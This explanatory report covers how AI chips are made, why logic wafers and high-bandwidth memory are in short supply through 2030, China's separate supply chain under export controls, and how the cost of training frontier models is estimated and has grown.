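Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design the most widely used AI chips, and most of these companies outsource manufacturing. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The finished design is a set of files that describe the physical layout of the circuits.

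Factories build the circuits on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that are typically 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Developing the coating uncovers parts of the surface, where other machines etch material away or add more. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. A tiny flaw can ruin a die, so output depends on both the number of wafers and the yield (the share of dies that work).

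The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print features smaller than a virus. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. One machine weighs 165 tons, and ASML sells several dozen a year. Its newer High-NA machines print even finer patterns. ASML's most important customer for AI is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC plans to wait until 2030 to use High-NA, when it expects the technology to be mature and affordable, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call. Until then, TSMC's growth depends on how many machines of the existing type it can get.

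TSMC makes the logic dies for nearly all leading AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, mostly in Taiwan. It names each generation of its manufacturing process after a length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres. These lengths no longer match the size of any particular part of the circuit, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They make it by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip.

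In advanced packaging, TSMC places the logic dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with thousands of tiny wires. A lithography machine can't print a die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers combine several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times the area of the largest possible die, and is developing packages of nine and 14 times that area. Larger packages hold more computing power, but each assembly mistake wastes a greater number of expensive parts.

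Manufacturers test the dies before packaging, to avoid wasting good memory on a bad processor, and test the finished chip again. Server makers then build the chips into racks. Nvidia's current racks connect 72 chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine. The company had trouble manufacturing these racks at first, and its denser Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly been delayed to 2028. Production is slow even without delays. In Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output, it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip.

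### How the shortage moved from packaging to wafers

Packaging and the production of high-bandwidth memory were the two slowest steps in making AI chips in 2023 and 2024. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, called CoWoS, needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and was expected to reach about 34,000 a month by the end of 2024. High-bandwidth memory was nearly sold out until 2026. Logic wafers were plentiful, as analysts expected Nvidia to ship up to 2 million H100s in 2024, which would have used only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity.

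Somala found that packaging and HBM still limited production in 2025. HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint by the end of the year. In December, a Micron executive called the situation "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

Logic wafers have also become scarce in 2026. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that supply was still far short of demand. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because TSMC is expanding but its customers keep raising their orders.

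One reason is that AI chips now use much more silicon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, most with two large logic dies. Those chips need about 12 million large dies, six times as many as 2 million H100s. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, also uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which phone makers want as well.

Apple took about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI considered it plausible that Nvidia would outbid Apple and other phone companies for the best wafers, but left this out of its main forecast. By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, accounted for 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones for 21%. AI companies can no longer gain much by taking wafers from phones, so further growth has to come mainly from new factories.

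### Why memory is short

HBM and ordinary DRAM begin as the same kind of wafer, so a company that wants to make more HBM has to make less ordinary memory until it can open another factory. Switching also reduces total memory output, because HBM dies need extra room for the connections that run vertically through them, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Micron has said that its HBM3E, the generation before the newest, takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory of the same total capacity.

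Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers a month and moves 20,000 of them from ordinary memory to HBM. Its output of ordinary memory falls by 20%. The HBM it gains equals only about 7% of its former output, so its total output falls by about 13%. AI can therefore cause a shortage of memory for phones even when no memory factory has closed. According to Epoch AI, much of the growth in HBM production in 2024 came from capacity that had been making ordinary DRAM.

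SK Hynix's results show how far prices have risen. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was 328% higher than a year earlier and its operating profit 632% higher, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Revenue therefore grew by a factor of 4.28, while operating costs, which are revenue minus operating profit, grew by a factor of only about 1.63. If the amount of memory sold had grown as fast as costs, the average price would have risen by a factor of:

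4.28 ÷ 1.63 ≈ 2.6

If the amount had grown by only 25%, about the rate SK Hynix expects for the DRAM market in 2027, the factor would be 3.4. Some of this increase reflects a shift towards expensive products such as HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, so the price of any one type of memory may have risen less. But SK Hynix's operating profit is now 80% of its revenue, which would hardly be possible if buyers had alternatives. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that makers of phones, computers and game consoles earn less on each device and find it harder to avoid raising prices.

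SK Hynix told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. It said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, and it expects the shortage to last through 2030. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), signed long-term contracts cover just over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and the rest of the "sold out" claim depends on purchases still under negotiation. The contracts are with 14 customers and usually last five years. A memory maker benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because they sign sooner and accept higher prices. But these contracts include deposits, so the buyers are also risking money on the forecast.

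Some customers are using less memory per chip. SK Hynix confirmed that some want HBM stacks with eight layers instead of 12. The same 24 memory dies can make two 12-layer stacks or three eight-layer ones, so a chip designer can build up to 50% more processors from the same supply. Each processor then has less memory, although HBM4E, the next generation, offsets much of the loss by fitting more data into each layer. Epoch AI reports that even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is lowering the memory specifications of its flagship chip for 2027.

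### Why new factories take years

A new chip factory typically reaches full production three to five years after the decision to build it. The owner has to secure a site with enough power and water, put up the building, fit out a clean room, install the machines and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. TSMC announced its second Arizona factory in December 2022. It has finished the building, is installing the machines and expects to start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than in its previous plan.

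Adding a factory to an established site is faster. TSMC said in October 2026 that it would build another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, and start mass production there in the first half of 2028. That would take less than two years, but demand for AI computing power can double in nine months.

TSMC is undertaking the largest expansion in its history. It plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. Over the next few years it will build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad. It expects to double its output of 2-nanometre wafers in 2027.

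Companies that supply AI chips have reason to fear building too much capacity. Epoch AI estimates that four leading chip designers paid about $53 billion in 2025 for all the components of their AI chips, including memory from suppliers other than TSMC. TSMC plans to spend more than that in 2026 alone. Factories last much longer than any chip design, and memory makers have lost money in past gluts. SK Hynix's share price fell by about half between mid-2026 and late October because investors worried that AI spending would slow.

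SK Hynix is speeding up construction of the outer buildings for its new factories in Yongin and Cheongju, but will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. This lets the company add capacity sooner when it decides to expand, without committing too early. It expects to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025, and considerably more in 2027. But it warns that more factories won't bring a matching increase in memory, because HBM needs more processing and each new generation of DRAM adds less capacity per wafer than earlier ones did.

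| Step | Main suppliers | Latest plans | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | new Nvidia generation (Feynman) in 2028 | a year or longer |
| EUV machines | ASML | High-NA machines at TSMC from 2030 | no figure |
| Logic wafers | TSMC | 2-nanometre output to double in 2027; three more 3-nanometre factories | under 2 years at an existing site, nearly 5 in Arizona |
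| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix's Cheongju M15X factory at full capacity by the end of 2026; Yongin to follow | shortage expected through 2030 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | new plants among the 13 planned in Taiwan; packages of 9 and 14 times the largest die | no figure |

Customers can do little to speed this up. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chip-making project, Terafab. TSMC is discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, but insists on running any factory involved. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, sees this as part of a wider pattern in which TSMC openly uses the bargaining power it gets from its technical lead and size. A new competitor would need the same ASML machines and years of practice to reach a good yield, so it is unlikely to relieve the shortage sooner than the factories TSMC is already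 building.

### How many chips there could be by 2030

In a 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single developer could devote the computing power of 20 million to 400 million H100 chips to one training run, with a middle estimate of 100 million. At the middle estimate, the run could reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly a thousand times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The low end would allow 10²⁹ FLOP, about half the size of the run that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

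Epoch AI reached this range by estimating leading-edge wafer production by 2030 and assuming that about a fifth of the wafers would go to data centre GPUs. It expected production of GPU dies to grow by 30 to 100% a year, in line with packaging and HBM production. It then assumed that one company would own 10 to 40% of the chips and use about 80% of its share for training. The range is wide mainly because of uncertainty about how quickly packaging and HBM production could expand.

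Analysts had expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, but Epoch AI now estimates that it sold about 2.7 million, including the H200, a version with more memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the total capacity of all AI chips sold passed 15 million H100-equivalents by around the end of 2025. Nvidia alone should produce one and a half times that capacity in 2026.

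Shipments of Google's chips, called TPUs, are growing even faster. Broadcom, which helps Google turn its designs into chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. Google used to keep nearly all its TPUs for its own data centres but now also sells them to others. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wanted at least a million, SemiAnalysis reported. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $16.7 billion in its latest fiscal quarter, more than triple that of a year earlier, and its chief executive thinks the business could double in 2027 (Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026)).

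TPUs give AI companies an alternative to Nvidia, but they add less to the world's supply than Broadcom's growth suggests. Google, like Nvidia, relies on TSMC for its logic dies and on the same three companies for HBM. When those suppliers are sold out, making more TPUs leaves fewer wafers for Nvidia.

The computing power that the industry adds each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. Epoch AI notes that it grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 was new. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak, and the slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers. The speed of each chip has risen about 1.6 times a year over the long term. If that also holds for the recent period, the number of chips has grown by:

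2.5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.56

An increase of 56% a year is near the middle of the 30 to 100% that Epoch AI assumed in 2024.

A rough projection can test the estimate for 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to reach nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Output would have to roughly double each year from 23 million in 2026, reaching about 48 million in 2027. Adding the 15 million sold before 2026 would bring the total to about 186 million by the end of 2028. The table shows the results if Nvidia's output then stays level or keeps doubling. Both cases assume that one company owns a fifth of all chips and uses 80% of its chips for a single run.

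| H100-equivalents | Output level after 2028 | Output doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2028 | 186 million | 186 million |
| Added in 2029 and 2030 | 200 million | 600 million |
| Total at the end of 2030 | 386 million | 786 million |
| Available for one training run | 62 million | 126 million |

Epoch AI's middle estimate of 100 million lies between the two results. The projection omits everything Google, Amazon and AMD will add after 2025, which lowers it, and assumes that no chips wear out, which raises it. Its 2028 figure also comes from a model of future HBM production, so a delay at the new memory factories would reduce it.

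These figures are inexact because chip companies rarely publish sales by model. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable because the company disclosed that it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025. Some of the chips that companies have received also can't be used yet because the data centres for them aren't ready.

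H100-equivalents also measure only arithmetic speed. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, depend heavily on memory and on connections between chips. By Epoch AI's measure, the capacity to run them grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing power grew 2.6 times. Counting H100-equivalents therefore understates how much a shortage of HBM affects AI services.

### What could stop production suddenly

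The limits described above slow the growth of chip supply, but a war, blockade or large earthquake in Taiwan could cut off most of the supply at once. Existing chips would keep running, but the world's total AI computing power would stop growing. If it would otherwise have grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 in a year, a year without new chips would leave it at 30 to 40% of what companies had planned for.

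Replacing TSMC's factories in Taiwan would take years, and 13 of the 18 or 19 new factories the company plans for the next few years are also in Taiwan. TSMC is building in Arizona, Japan and Germany too, and is considering Texas, but it says production abroad is more expensive and will reduce its profit margins. A foreign factory that makes only logic dies could not produce finished AI chips by itself, because the dies still need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

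Chip factories also depend on a steady supply of energy and gases. Taiwan imports well over 90% of its energy and generates nearly half of its electricity from natural gas, which arrives by ship. Taiwan can store at most about two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade could shut down factories without damaging them. Even a short power failure can ruin wafers that have spent months in production.

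Helium, which factories use to cool wafers during processing, comes mostly from natural gas fields in a few countries, including the United States and Qatar. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine supplied about half of the purified neon for lithography lasers. After the invasion, chip companies avoided a shutdown by using their stocks, recycling gas and finding new suppliers. This suggests they can manage a shortage of a single gas, but they could not use stocks to get through a long power cut because no company keeps months of electricity in reserve.

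China and its rivals can each threaten the other's supplies. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China dominant in critical raw materials and the rich democracies dominant in semiconductors. China could therefore retaliate against limits on the chips and machines it can buy by restricting materials that chip factories need.

### China's separate supply chain

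The United States and several allies restrict what China can buy at several steps of chip production, including EUV machines, logic dies and HBM. American rules first covered manufacturing equipment and particular companies, then advanced AI chips in general from October 2022. The US government tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had made for China, and later that year it partly relaxed them.

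Smuggling has weakened the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Even counting smuggled and Chinese-made chips, only about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, should make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. They will supply as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output and less than half of what Broadcom shipped for Google in a single quarter. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into the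 same area as TSMC does.

Huawei's most urgent problem is getting enough HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before new export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Huawei has responded by making one version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory. That version handles the first stage of inference, when the model processes a request, and Huawei saves its HBM for the version that generates the answer.

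Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the growth of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from satellite images, the size of its cooling equipment and company statements. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. By August 2026 three buildings had a combined capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

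Horinger's computing equipment has a power capacity of 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A real H100 and the computing hardware around it need about 1.4 kilowatts, so Huawei's hardware uses roughly 50% more power for the same amount of computing. China can probably supply the extra power, since Goujon and colleagues rate the country ahead of its rivals in energy, but it can't easily get more chips. About a quarter of the rack space in the area's data centres is reportedly empty, which is consistent with a chip shortage but could have other causes. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, a 74% increase in 18 months. At the recent global growth rate, the computing power that the industry adds each quarter would quadruple in that time.

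DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, is building its own site in Inner Mongolia. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with HBM, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make, TechNode (2026) reports. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 in 2026, so DeepSeek's order would equal about half that year's output. The 160,000 chips would supply about as much computing power as Horinger does now. DeepSeek plans to use them to run its models, not to train them. It tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, but returned to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run.

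Americans disagree about whether to sell China more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's estimates support this, since 3 million H200s would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. To get a licence for the H200, exporters must show that the exports won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. That is hard to show while TSMC and the memory makers can't meet demand.

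A counterargument is that restrictions push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and that their engineers then help find and fix faults in Huawei's software, as American AI companies have done for Nvidia. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Better software also can't make up for a shortage of memory. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's HBM production capacity grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than Nvidia should make in 2026.

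## What it costs to train a frontier model

Chips are the largest cost in training a model, so a shortage of them makes every run more expensive. Honest estimates of the cost of training the same model can differ by a factor of 20 or more, because they count different things. One may cover only the chips' time during the final run, which produces the released model. Another may cover the purchase of the chips, or all the research that came before.

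### Four ways to count

The simplest method is to price the final run as if the developer had rented every chip. This takes only the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and an hourly price. Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, on H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in theory, and a well-run training run gets about 40% of that:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour

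5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 350 million chip-hours

350 million × $2 ≈ $0.7 billion

Epoch AI's lower estimate for Grok 4, about $490 million, implies that the chips ran at about 56% of their theoretical speed. That assumption changes the estimated cost by $200 million. The hourly price matters as much, since $1.50 would lower the example's cost to $0.5 billion and $3 would raise it to $1 billion.

Chips still work after a run, so a developer that owns them may prefer to count only the value they lose during it, which accountants call the amortised cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips do more arithmetic for the same money. Their formula is roughly:

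amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The factor 8,760 converts hours to years, and 0.32 is the continuous annual rate equivalent to losing 28% of value in a year. Over a three-month training run, new hardware loses about 8% of its purchase price in value. Electricity is an additional cost.

Someone still has to pay for the other 92%. To finish the example run in 100 days, a developer needs about 145,000 H100s and 250 megawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of AI data centres at $38 billion per gigawatt, so this one would cost about $9 billion. The figure is slightly lower when based on Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which serves Anthropic. Epoch AI puts that data centre's cost at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each, which comes to about $7 billion for 145,000. The purchase price shows who can afford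 to train a model of this size, while the rental price is a better guide to what one more model costs a company that already has the chips.

The full cost of developing a model also includes failed runs, smaller experiments and staff. The experiments alone can cost several times as much as the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs accounted for 10% to 23% of what three AI companies spent on compute for research and development.

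### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million model

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 of them and finished the main stage of training in under two months. The company stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but people often repeated it without that caveat.

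The same model gets very different prices under the other methods:

| What the price covers | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost during the final run | about $4.5 million |
| Rent for the final run | $5.6 million |
| Final run plus a share of the company's other research computing | $25 million to $58 million |
| Purchase of the 2,048-chip cluster | about $120 million |

Only the rental figure comes from DeepSeek. The purchase price is based on $30,000 per chip, doubled to include servers and networking, in line with Cottier and colleagues' cost factors. The estimate of lost value assumes that the hardware was a year old when training began, and electricity would add about $0.3 million. The research estimate assumes that final runs used 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's research computing, the same share as at the companies Denain and Wu studied. None of the four figures includes staff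 costs.

The number of chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's model is about what one would expect, though some people doubted that the company could have trained it so cheaply. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) derives 2.5 million chip-hours from the model's size and training data, and a cost of $2.9 million at a lower hourly price. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour.

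The $5.6 million can fairly be compared with the cost of another final training run, but comparing it with the billions OpenAI spends in a year is misleading. The final run of Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, or $62 million at the same rental rate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates the two models' performance as similar, or DeepSeek's as better, so DeepSeek matched Llama five months later for about an eleventh of the cost. Most of the saving came from the model's design, a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that it suffered from the bans on shipping advanced chips.

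MiniMax, another Chinese developer, put the cost of its M1 model's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, at $0.53 million. That figure covers three weeks on 512 chips but not the training of the model M1 was built on. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025.

### The 2024 study and its billion-dollar projection

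Before 2024 there were few public estimates of training costs. Cottier and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Stanford University, selected 41 models from a database of 796 notable ones. Each came out between late 2015 and the end of 2023 and was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The team collected 142 historical prices for buying or renting chips and applied the methods described above. Google didn't sell its TPUs at the time, so the team estimated their value from manufacturing costs and the prices of similar chips.

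The amortised cost of the final training run, including energy, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices grew at almost the same rate, a factor of 2.5 a year, but were about twice as high. Without the models trained on TPUs, growth was closer to a factor of 3 a year. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%.

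Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware accounted for 47% to 64% of it, research staff for 29% to 49% and energy for only 2% to 6%. The staff share is the least certain, because they based it on the number of contributors each developer listed. For most models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the project and earned about $330,000 a year, including company shares. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, but its 941 listed contributors may have inflated the estimate. The estimates exclude the cost of data centre buildings and of acquiring training data.

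The cost of training a frontier model depends heavily on the accounting method. For GPT-4, the amortised cost was $40 million for the final run and $90 million for the hardware used over its whole development. Buying the cluster cost about $800 million.

If training costs grow 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they will pass $1 billion around the beginning of 2027. Some people in the industry expected this to happen much sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that a developer would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and that runs of up to $10 billion would follow within two years.

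GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive model OpenAI trained in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the middle of these ranges, renting the chips would have cost about $0.4 billion. The cost would have reached $1 billion only if all three numbers were near the top of their ranges.

GPT-6 Astra's training run, the largest known today, used 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 650 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation. Renting those hours at $2 each would cost $1.3 billion, so by rental price the first billion-dollar run has probably already happened. But the projection was for amortised cost, which was about half the rental price in the 2024 study and about four fifths in the DeepSeek calculation above. Those ratios would put GPT-6 Astra between $0.65 billion and $1 billion. The trend gives about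 $0.86 billion for September 2026, when OpenAI released the model.

The projection has therefore held up well, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI probably used newer chips that do more arithmetic per dollar, which would make the run cheaper than this estimate. But a model without a published compute figure may have cost more. At the faster growth rate in Epoch AI's data, 3.5 times a year, the amortised cost would have reached about $3.2 billion by September 2026, and no known run comes close to that.

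### What the companies spend now

Renting the hardware for GPT-6 Astra's final training run would cost less than 3% of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion that year, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Anthropic's figures are more detailed because the company has filed to sell shares to the public. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year and up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, so Anthropic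 spent about 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in that period. The share was somewhat higher in the third quarter, when revenue was $17 billion.

Part of the increase comes from higher prices. By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. At $2.60 an hour, the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $0.9 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has told investors that computing power bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. The company has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, which would rent for $5.3 billion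 a year at $2 an hour. The share of Colossus 2 included in the deal isn't public, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

Rising rents call into question the amortised method's assumption that chips lose value steadily. An old chip that earns more this year than last has probably kept more of its value than the formula allows. The method would therefore understate the cost of a training run on that chip if the owner could have rented it out instead.

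### Final runs, experiments and inference

Anthropic's $10 billion covers both research and serving customers, and the total doesn't show how much went to each. The best evidence on the split comes from earlier years. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and $1.8 billion on inference. About $0.5 billion of the research spending went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

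Denain and Wu tested whether OpenAI was unusual by examining two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had to disclose their research computing costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The companies had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP in each final training run and convert it into dollars. The inference shares in the table come from a separate breakdown by Epoch AI, except OpenAI's. The figures cover 2024 for OpenAI, 2025 for Anthropic and parts of those two years for the others.

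| Company | Final runs as a share of research computing | Inference as a share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 26% |
| Anthropic | unknown | 40% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 21% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 5% |

These shares have wide margins of error. OpenAI's come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread some research costs over several years. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the cost, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people fix faults or wait for the next job.

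Even so, research computing cost between 4 and 10 times as much as final runs at all three companies. Cottier and colleagues had assumed, based mostly on models from 2020 to 2022, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, because a company's research budget also pays for work that never leads to a released model. But doubling the cost of a final run will probably still give far too low an estimate of the cost of development.

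A company behind the frontier could skip many of these experiments because it can see which ideas worked for others. It may also train on the output of a better model. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

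Inference is taking a growing share of computing spending as more people use AI. OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, while its total cloud computing bill reportedly reached $16 billion. If both figures are right, research's share of the total fell from about 74% to 56% in a year.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper while the frontier gets more expensive

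The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, a task that costs $1 today would cost between 11 cents and a tenth of a cent in a year. Training has also become cheaper, as the comparison between Llama and DeepSeek shows. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

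Better chips and better methods make every training run more productive, including the largest. Suppose a leading model costs $100 million to train, and these improvements cut the cost of repeating that run by two-thirds each year. Two years later, training a model of the same ability costs $11 million. A developer that has meanwhile multiplied its budget by 2.4 each year is spending $576 million. That buys as much training as $5.2 billion would have bought at the start, so its model is much better than the original, though also much more expensive.

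Because of the scaling laws, staying ahead takes ever larger training runs. A developer that took the savings and stopped increasing its budget would soon be selling something that many others can offer. Anthropic is already under some of this pressure, as lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Cheaper AI also leads people to use more of it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total consumption because demand grows faster than the cost of each use falls. AI developers are among the heaviest users. Measured at the prices customers pay, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers has recently doubled about every month. That rate can't last, since it would multiply use by about 4,000 in a year, but this use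 adds a cost to developing new models that barely existed when Cottier and colleagues did their study.

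## Who pays for AI data centres and whether the money could run out

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for a large share of the world's AI data centres. Their capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that their forecasts for the whole year total $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. About a third of Amazon's spending in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division.

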